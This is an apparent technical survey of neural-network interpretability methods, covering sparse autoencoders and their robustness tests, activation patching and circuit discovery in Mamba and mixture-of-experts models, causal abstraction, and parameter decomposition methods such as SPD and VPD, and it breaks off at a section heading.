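SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version in every layer tested except the deepest, so a researcher may not need a new SAE after every round of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also used the features to study the order in which Dream fills in tokens. On 800 maths problems, a random order gave 8% accuracy, while two orders that started with the most confident predictions gave 56% and 59%. With the two better orders, the features at masked positions changed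 more in the early passes and then settled. Three orders are too few to establish that this pattern improves accuracy.

### Tests against random networks

SAE features, like attribution maps, can look convincing even when a network's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar in many settings. The curves for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, though the gap was clearer for smaller models.

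This probably happens because text already has a sparse structure. A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for one word. A description such as "this feature responds to the word 'percent'" is then easy to verify. In a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In trained networks, but not in random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Anyone who applies an SAE to a new architecture can run the same comparison, because any network can be given random weights.

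Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. They froze its encoder or its dictionary at random values, or let each dictionary entry change only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The last restriction still leaves considerable room for learning, since a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a component of 0.6 in a new direction. But the narrow gaps show that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

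Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the top-k design recovered 43%. These SAEs usually missed rare features, the kind someone would look for when auditing a model for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

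### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found a fixed set of features in a network, training it again from a different random start should give the same set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by pairing the features of two SAEs and counting a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 33,000 features on Pythia-160M. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight, and some of these unmatched features had good descriptions. SAEs trained with the coefficient penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs did.

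Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features recurred more consistently. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, though most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The higher figure may partly reflect the smaller dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries share more features across runs.

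Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments.

The individual unstable features didn't recur, but the region of activation space they covered did. This is possible because different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as two different pairs of entries gave exactly (2.6, 0.8) in the earlier example. An unstable feature may therefore capture a real part of the network's representation, but a researcher has no reason to treat its particular direction as the correct way to divide that part up. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most. These SAEs explained about as much variance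 as ordinary ones, but building them required training several SAEs first.

### Simpler methods and the case for discovery

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 138 studies. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often did no better than much simpler methods when the researcher already knew which concept to look for. In one benchmark that steered a Llama model towards a chosen language, using the difference of average activations scored 84.5, while applying the same method to SAE features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. For classification, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that the apparent advantage of SAE-based probes shrank when ordinary probes could also combine information from every token in the text.

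The main reply is that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. Researchers have to suspect gender bias before they can train a probe for it, while an SAE trained on a hiring model could reveal a bias that nobody had thought to label. This argument suits unfamiliar architectures well, because researchers know less in advance about what those networks represent.

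But discovery depends on trusting a feature's description, and the tests on random networks call that trust into question. Instability also affects discovery more than detection, since the one dictionary a researcher trains may lack an important concept. Researchers can manage both problems by treating a feature as a hypothesis. After finding a candidate concept with an SAE, they can label examples of it, train an ordinary probe, and check whether the probe can detect the concept without the SAE.

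Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known property, and trying steering vectors for controlling outputs before training an SAE. They consider an SAE more worthwhile when its features will help answer many different questions, or when it has shown a clear advantage in precision or cost.

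## Testing explanations by intervening on the network

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can suggest what a network represents, but neither shows that the network uses it. To test this, researchers change the corresponding activation, run the rest of the network, and see what happens to the output.

Intervening works on any architecture because every network is a computational graph, a set of quantities that each depend on earlier ones. A researcher can overwrite any of these quantities and let the network recompute everything that depends on it. The quantity could be an attention head's output, a filter's response to part of an image, or one entry in a recurrent state. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalises this by treating a network as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. The definition doesn't mention layers or attention,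 and it allows variables that depend on each other in a loop.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces an activation to remove the information it carries. Take again the network with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) and y = 0.5h₁ + h₂. The input (3, 1) gives h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1 and y = 3. There are three common ways to ablate h₂:

- Zero ablation sets h₂ to 0, so y = 2.
- Mean ablation sets h₂ to its average over many inputs. If the average is 0.5, y = 2.5.
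- Resample ablation takes h₂ from a different input. The input (5, 1) gives h₂ = 3, so y = 5.

Replacing an activation with zero or an average can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and the output may change for that reason alone. Resample ablation instead uses a value the network computed on another input, though that value may not fit with the other activations. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may do the same job as the ablated part.

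Activation patching is resample ablation with carefully matched inputs. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, used it to find where a model recalls a fact:

1. In the clean run, give the model "Michael Jordan professionally played" and record its activations. It answers "basketball".
2. In the corrupted run, replace the name with "Pelé". The model answers "soccer".
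3. In the patched run, give the model the Pelé prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run.

If p is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the indirect effect of that activation is

(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. In the small network, the clean input (5, 1) gives y = 6 and the corrupted input (3, 1) gives y = 3. Patching h₁ raises y to 4 and patching h₂ raises it to 5, so their scores are 1/3 and 2/3. The scores add up to 1 only because y is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. In a deeper network they often don't, and a single score can fall below 0 or above 1.

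Patching can also change several correlated variables at once, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends control patches on unrelated activations. *RouteVerify* (2026) used a simpler control, patching a run with its own activations. If the output changes, the code has a bug. This is an easy first test when adapting patching software to a new architecture.

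### Gradient approximations and circuit discovery

Full patching needs a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching instead estimates every effect from one clean run, one corrupted run and one gradient calculation:

effect ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂m/∂h

Here m is the output measure, such as the score of the right answer. Because the estimate uses a single gradient, it can miss the effect of a large change. Suppose that x₁ − 2x₂, the quantity inside h₂, is −1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching in the clean value raises y by 3, but the gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimated effect is 0. Averaging gradients along the path between the two values, as integrated gradients does, corrects this error.

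Circuit discovery looks for a small part of the graph that can still perform a task. In a network with a residual stream, each layer's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so there is an edge from every layer to every later one. Researchers can corrupt the edge from layer i to layer j by changing only what layer j receives:

inputⱼ ← inputⱼ − outputᵢ + corrupted outputᵢ

Intervening on an edge changes the output that one layer sends to one later layer, while all other layers still receive the original output. A model with 48 layers has 1,225 of these edges, including those from the token embeddings and to the final output. The ACDC algorithm works backwards from the output, tests each edge with a separate run, and drops the edges that have little effect. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to rank all the edges at once, then keeps the fewest top-ranked edges that reach a target accuracy.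 Both methods return a list of connections, and a person still has to work out what the connections do.

### A circuit in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied these tools to a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The model had to complete prompts like "Ann, Ben and Cal went to the shop. Cal and Ann gave a book to", where the answer is "Ben". It answered correctly about 96% of the time.

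Patching a layer's input had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. The researchers then blocked every layer from passing task information between tokens, and unblocked layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of unblocked layers included layers 15 and 39, but only 18% included layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems to matter mainly for processing each token on its own.

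Each Mamba layer contains a short convolution that mixes a token with the few before it. In layer 39, for unknown reasons, this convolution moved the information about each name one token forward before it entered the recurrent state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also averaged the activations that entered the state for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This raised the new name's score above the original's more than 95% of the time, which suggests that the layer represents names linearly. An average taken from one of the first three name positions also worked in the other two, but much less well in the second sentence, where names appear again.

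The automated methods also worked. Edge attribution patching found a circuit with about 85% accuracy. ACDC then removed more connections, including some inside the layers, and the resulting circuit scored 88% on held-out prompts. This circuit also included the forward shift of names in layer 39, which the researchers had already found by hand.

Most of the transfer was easy because Mamba has a residual stream, which lets the edge formula apply unchanged. The researchers had to add places to patch, such as the convolution and the recurrent state. Their account of the circuit is incomplete because they didn't establish what information the earlier layers move between tokens or how the layers after 39 decode the answer. All the prompts also came from four very similar templates, so the circuit may not describe how the model handles names in ordinary text.

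### Locating and editing facts in Mamba

Sharma and colleagues compared a Mamba model with a Pythia transformer, both with 2.8 billion parameters. They patched Mamba's residual stream on 400 facts and found strong effects at the last token of the subject, such as "Jordan", in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Transformers have the same pattern, but their MLPs have strong effects only at the subject. No component of Mamba had strong effects only there.

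This made it unclear where to apply the fact-editing method ROME, which normally edits an MLP. Sharma and colleagues tested edits to three matrices in each Mamba layer, using 2,000 false facts, such as moving a politician to another country. A combined score measured whether an edit worked, also applied to rephrased prompts, and left similar facts alone. Edits to any of the three could score highly in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the layer's output matrix did best.

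Patching would have suggested editing Mamba's gate, which controls how much of the recurrent output gets through, because the gate's effects were concentrated at the subject, as an MLP's are. But edits to the gate's matrix suddenly became less effective in some middle layers. Patching can show where information about a fact passes through a network, but that isn't necessarily the best place to change the fact.

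Attention knock-out, which blocks one token from attending to another, transferred least well to Mamba. Mamba's convolution and the non-linear step after it mix tokens before the recurrent state stores them, so the researchers couldn't remove one token's contribution to another. They could only hide a token from all later tokens, by replacing its input to the convolution with an average. Hiding the tokens outside the subject in the early and middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half. The experiment can't show whether information goes straight to the final token or passes through the tokens between.

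Sharma and colleagues speculate that models recall facts at the end of the subject because they process text in order and cannot identify the subject before then. If so, other left-to-right models should show the same pattern, while a diffusion language model might not. One Mamba model and one transformer are too few to establish this.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Patching an activation in a mixture-of-experts model can also change which experts the later layers select, as Barez and colleagues point out. This is a problem because the change in output then combines the effects of the new value and the different experts.

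Suppose a router uses expert A when h is below 1 and expert B otherwise. Expert A outputs 2h, and expert B outputs h + 3. Patching h from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the output from 1.8 to 4.1. Expert A would have output only 2.2 at the new value, so the change in h accounts for 0.4 of the increase and the switch to expert B accounts for the other 1.9. An estimate based on the gradient at h = 0.9 includes only the 0.4.

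Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured this problem in two large models in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026). They replaced active experts in up to three layers and used gradients and second derivatives at five points to predict how the gap between two answers' scores would change. They then repeated the test while forcing later layers to keep their original experts.

| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
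|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, later experts free to change | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Average prediction error, later experts fixed | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |
| Average size of effect with later experts fixed, relative to free | 91.2% | 92.8% |

Switches between experts caused nearly all of the prediction error, even though holding the experts fixed made the effects only slightly smaller on average. Using 20 points instead of five barely reduced the error, because gradients don't capture the jumps these switches cause. Xu and colleagues reduced the error by 22% to 63% with a method that estimates the later switches, but it currently takes more computation than running the edited model.

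A researcher can separate a patch's direct effect from its effect on routing by patching twice, once with the selection of experts fixed and once with it free to change. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) describes a fixed-routing version that patches one expert's contribution and compares the result with patching other active experts in the same layer. Fixing the routing isolates that expert's contribution. But the patch might otherwise have changed which experts were active, so only the free-routing version measures what the model would do.

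*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested whether summary statistics could replace interventions for identifying the most important experts in three mixture-of-experts models. None of the statistics, including how often the router chose an expert, reliably predicted how much removing that expert would matter.

The number of possible circuits is also a problem. A layer that uses 8 of 256 experts, as in Qwen3.6, can select them in about 410 trillion ways. A circuit found on one set of prompts may therefore involve experts that the model doesn't use on other prompts.

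### Matching a network to an algorithm

Activation patching measures whether an activation affects the network's output. Causal abstraction tests the more specific claim that the network carries out a particular algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step procedure: write down an algorithm with intermediate variables, match each variable to a site in the network, and check whether changing the site has the same effect as changing the variable.

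One example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some site, and then adds z. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and copying the activation at that site into a run on a base input, (1, 2, 3). If the hypothesis is right, the site now holds 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the base input's 3, and the output changes from 6 to 12.

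One successful swap is not enough. If the site held y + z instead, the output would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Changing the source input to (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses:

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

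Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

A variable can also be spread over several neurons. Suppose two neurons hold s + d and s − d, where s is the sum we want to swap and d is something unrelated. The base activations are (4, 2), so s = 3 and d = 1, and the source activations are (11, 7), so s = 9 and d = 2. Copying only the first neuron gives (11, 2), which changes both s and d. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates s from d, so a researcher can swap s alone and rotate back to get (10, 8). Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation in which swaps change the network's output as the explanation predicts.

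Geiger and colleagues tested their procedure on BERT, a transformer, and an LSTM. Given two sentences with words such as "every" and "not", the models had to decide whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. BERT partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm for the task, and the LSTM didn't. But BERT was right 88% of the time and the LSTM only 46%, so the LSTM may not have learned a good algorithm for the test to find. BERT had also been pretrained on other text, while the LSTM started from random weights. Researchers can run the same test on both architectures, but this result is weak evidence about what LSTMs can learn.

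### Maps that can match any algorithm

The rotation is an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates before the swap and back afterwards. Causal abstraction doesn't require this map to be a rotation, or even linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task.

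The addition example shows why. Suppose each input produces a different activation vector at some layer. A complex enough map could recognise the vector for (1, 2, 3), look up 1 + 2 = 3, and store this 3 in a separate coordinate. After a researcher swaps in the 9 from the source input, the reverse map could look up some activation that makes the network output 12. The map would then be doing the addition, while the network would only have to distinguish its inputs and be able to output 12.

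The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to line up with the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these are realistic for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also proved that the second is almost certainly true of a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision.

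Their experiments went further than the theorem by using networks that could not perform the task. They trained alignment maps for Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on an indirect-object task like the one used for Mamba. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a non-linear map, untrained models of every size reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after training. On a second task, which asked whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, a small untrained network scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

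Not every match worked in practice. On the second task, an algorithm that copied the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a non-linear map that was too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. On the indirect-object task, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that nobody then knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. But the small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied did use a non-linear code, which a linear map would miss. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that an unfamiliar architecture uses linear codes.

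Linear maps can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports cases where they combined causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers were looking for. More flexible maps increased the risk. In one example, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

A better reply is to test whether the map generalises. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low. The maps that scored 100% were tested on the same names they were trained on, though in different sentences. Holding out random examples is therefore too weak a test. For the addition network, a researcher could train the map without any input that contains a 7, then check whether swaps involving 7 still work. They could also train an equally complex map on a copy of the network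 with random weights. If that map scores just as well, the match is due to the map rather than to what the network learned.

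## Decomposing a network's parameters

Circuit discovery starts from a list of parts to test, which researchers usually take from the architecture, such as layers, attention heads or experts. But a network may spread one computation over several of these parts, and a new architecture will have different ones. Parameter decomposition instead splits the trained weights into a sum of parts, using gradient descent to choose the split. Every trained network has weights, and the method's developers say it should work on any architecture.

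### What makes a good split

A network's weights form one long vector. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that training creates a network's mechanisms by moving this vector, so it is natural to look for mechanisms that are vectors in the same space. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may be in several layers, but they still form one vector, with an entry for every weight in the network. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs that require the fact, and on no others.

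There are endless ways to split a vector into a sum. Splitting by neuron, for example, gives parts that add up exactly, but one neuron often does several unrelated jobs. Researchers therefore want a split that meets four criteria:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- Each part is as simple as possible.
- For any input, someone can remove the parts it doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

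Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that without the last criterion, a split could be a lookup table of the training data. For example, if a network computes y = 2x with a single weight of 2, someone could split the weight into 100 parts of size 2, one for each training input, and a remainder of −198. These add up to 2, and each input needs only its own part, because that part alone gives the right answer. But keeping another of the 100 parts as well doubles the output, so the split fails the last criterion.

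The same criterion counts parts that cancel each other out as needed. If one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

### A matrix with more parts than dimensions

Consider a small network that squeezes three input features into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx)

W is a 2-by-3 matrix whose columns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, the input is (0, 1, 0) and the two hidden numbers are (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying these by Wᵀ gives (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and the ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so the network recovers (0, 1, 0).

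W splits naturally into three parts, each of which keeps one column and sets the other two to zero. Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, gives only two, because a matrix with two rows has a rank of at most two. SVD has several equally valid answers for this matrix, and in one of them the parts are the top row and the bottom row. The table shows what happens to the input (0, 1, 0) when parts are removed from W.

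| Split | Removed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| By column | Columns 1 and 3 | (0, 1, 0) |
| By column | Column 2 | (0, 0, 0) |
| SVD | Top row | (0, 0.75, 0) |
| SVD | Bottom row | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

The input needs only one of the three parts in the column split, but it needs both parts of this SVD. An input with only the third feature also needs both SVD parts. Among single-feature inputs, only the one with the first feature needs just one.

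The column split works because of the ReLU. Without it, the output would be (−0.5, 1, −0.5), and removing column 1 would change the first entry from −0.5 to 0. All three parts would then be necessary for every input. A good split of a matrix therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with the result, which SVD ignores.

### Choosing parts by their gradients

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a fixed number of parts P₁, P₂ and so on, each as large as the whole network. For each input x, training does the following:

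1. Run the original network and compute the gradient of its outputs with respect to the weights.
2. Use these gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output.
3. Add up only the k parts with the largest contributions, and run the network again with these weights, κ(x).
4. Adjust the parts to reduce three losses.

The first loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the parts. The second is the difference between the outputs in steps 1 and 3. The third penalises the singular values of the active parts' matrices, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1, which favours simple parts that involve few directions and few layers. In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more parts than others.

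Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy networks whose correct decomposition they believed they knew. The first was a version of the squeezing network above, which APD split into one part per feature. The second appeared to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and the third spread such functions over more than one layer. APD recovered the expected parts in all three, with small errors.

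The second network was a poor test. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced its surprisingly good performance to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing, so the network probably wasn't computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

APD was also impractical for larger networks. Splitting a network into 100 parts takes 100 times the memory of the network. The right value of k is unknown for a real network, and APD found the right parts only within a narrow range of settings. It uses gradients to estimate which parts matter, but gradients can miss the effect of removing a part completely.

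### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced most of this procedure. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts uvᵀ. Each part takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v and outputs u scaled by the result. Storing a part takes only two vectors, and a matrix can have more parts than its rank, as in the three-column example.

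SPD drops k and the gradient estimates. A small network predicts each part's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, for each input. Training then multiplies the part by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole. A part with g = 0.6 keeps between 60% and 100% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and whole. If the network's output changes when a part shrinks, training has to raise that part's g.

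The full loss has four terms:

- the squared difference between the original matrices and the sums of their parts
- the change in output when random masks apply to every matrix at once
- the change in output when they apply to one matrix at a time
- the sum of gᵖ over all parts, which pushes importances towards zero.

Without the last term, the small networks could set every g to 1 and never remove anything.

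SPD recovered the expected parts in all three of APD's toy networks. It also succeeded on two harder networks on which APD had failed: a squeezing network with an extra middle layer and a deeper version of the multi-layer network. But each part belongs to a single matrix, so researchers have to group parts afterwards to find a mechanism that spans several matrices. This was easy in the toy networks because the mechanisms were already known.

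Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to transformers. The original importance predictor took one activation at a time as input, so it would give both occurrences of a word the same importance even if the model used only one of them. Christensen and Smith added a small attention network that lets the predictor use the rest of the sequence.

The first target was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to find an earlier marker token and repeat the token that followed it. SPD needed one part for each query and key matrix, and one for the first layer's value matrix. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. This decomposition matches the expected two-step induction circuit.

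Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing one or two of these parts in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on its answer for the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The researchers also checked the edits on 100 synthetic facts, but a decomposition based on two sentences can't show what else those parts do.

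### Ablation chosen to do the most damage

Random masks can miss a bad split because, if only a few combinations of removals ruin the output, random sampling will rarely find them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found that SPD-style training on a language model left combinations of removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps the random masks and adds masks chosen to change the output as much as possible. A second optimiser finds these masks by gradient ascent on the values of r, while the main optimiser adjusts the parts and importances to keep the output from changing. Parts with g = 1 are essential and stay whole, so the second optimiser can shrink only parts with g below 1.

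An unrestricted search would be too strict a test. Suppose 100 unused mechanisms each add a little noise to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. Together they cancel, but removing only the negative ones adds 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want such cases to make all 100 mechanisms count as important, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the second optimiser use the same masks on every text in a batch. It then has to find flaws that affect many texts, instead of exploiting the noise in one. How robust a good decomposition should be is still an open question.

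VPD also adds a penalty on parts that many inputs need. For each part, if s is the sum of gᵖ over all tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s)

A single part that is fully important on 8 tokens has a penalty of 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two parts that are each important on 4 of those tokens have a total penalty of 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6. The basic importance penalty is the same in both cases, so this extra term encourages VPD to separate two unrelated mechanisms that happen to fit in one rank-one matrix.

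The remaining loss shrinks the difference between each original matrix and the sum of its parts. VPD treats this difference as one more part with an importance of zero, so both kinds of mask can remove it.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, leaving out the embeddings. About 10,000 of these parts were meaningfully important at least once, and the model needed an average of 205 of them per token.

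The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts in place. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it predicted equally well.

| Parts in place | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

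Keeping only the important parts for each token raises the loss by 0.23. The model spent the last 88% of its training lowering the loss by that amount, so the decomposition leaves out a good deal of what the model learned.

It also meets the removal criterion only partly. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence between the new and original predictions was 0.83. It reached 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the original behaviour was gone. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they expect that a better method could be much more robust.

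Transcoders predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. When VPD and transcoders were each used to replace all four of the model's MLPs, and each was trained with its usual objective, VPD gave better predictions for a given number of active parts. This comparison gives VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer.

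When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD no longer did best. The best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2 in the conditions they were trained for, compared with about 0.4 for VPD. But transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they instead received activations containing errors from earlier replacements. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, so its parts are probably closer to what the model's own layers compute.

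VPD also didn't keep producing narrower parts as its capacity grew. The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when Bushnaq and colleagues raised the capacity eightfold, whereas transcoders used almost all of theirs.

Like sparse autoencoders, however, VPD gives different results with different random seeds. When the researchers matched each part to the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, though it was about 0.5 for the read and write vectors separately. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, since many settings of its weights can produce the same behaviour. If so, a part found in one run is not necessarily *the* mechanism for a behaviour.

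### Attention spread over several heads

Tools that treat each attention head as a unit can miss a computation that several heads share. VPD splits the query and key matrices for all heads together. Each part has one read vector v for the whole layer, and its write vector u has a separate section for each head. Leaving out the adjustment for token positions, the score that head h gives to token s when processing token t is a sum over pairs of query parts c and key parts d:

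score = Σ (x_t · v_c)(u_c · u_d)(v_d · x_s)

where x_t and x_s are the two tokens' activations, and u_c and u_d are the sections for head h. If a pair has read values of 2 and 3, and its write vectors have a product of 0.5 in one head and 0.3 in another, it adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.8 to the second's.

In the model's second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query part and one key part that direct attention to recent tokens. Both are active almost everywhere. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query parts made little difference. This is good evidence that the heads share a single mechanism.

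Other pairs are more selective. In one, a query part that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with a key part for "it" to detect phrases like "it is". The detector is crude, because it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

VPD also raises doubts about circuits that researchers find by looking for the smallest set of parts that gives the right answer. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. A standard search found six parts that raised this to 0.895 when everything else was absent. But when the other parts could return in damaging combinations, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that allowed for such combinations kept 150 parts, and the probability then fell only to 0.443.

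The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever the model does to suppress other answers. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits have the same flaw. Their test is severe, and some of the 150 parts may not matter in normal use. Still, when a circuit does better than the whole network, it is a sign that something is missing from the circuit.

### Editing one part by hand

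If a part implements a mechanism, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part of an MLP's output matrix that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write vector with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby text than the manual edit did, but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. The researchers say they chose this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit confirms what this part does, but it doesn't show that parameter decomposition is a better way to edit models.

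### Objections from other researchers

In a forum discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a commenter pointed out that SPD had left the MLP output matrices in one toy network whole, and worried that it would do the same in real transformers. An author of the method replied that networks often use an output matrix as a single linear map, because reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise, and that leaving the matrix whole would then be correct. VPD later found the emoticon part and several similar ones in an MLP output matrix, which is evidence against the commenter's worry.

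The commenter also suspected that SPD couldn't find more parts in a matrix than the matrix's larger dimension. The author disagreed and mentioned a preliminary result from a tiny language model in which SPD had found far more. The attention layer described above doesn't settle this, because VPD used only 15, 48, 226 and 97 parts for its four 768-by-768 matrices.

A commenter on a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later objected that the approach relies on each mechanism being active on only a few tokens. One of the developers replied that VPD can find mechanisms that are always active, such as the one for recent tokens, but conceded that it would struggle to separate several mechanisms in one layer if all of them were active on every token. The criteria don't distinguish such mechanisms, because all of them are needed on every input.

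### Costs and settings

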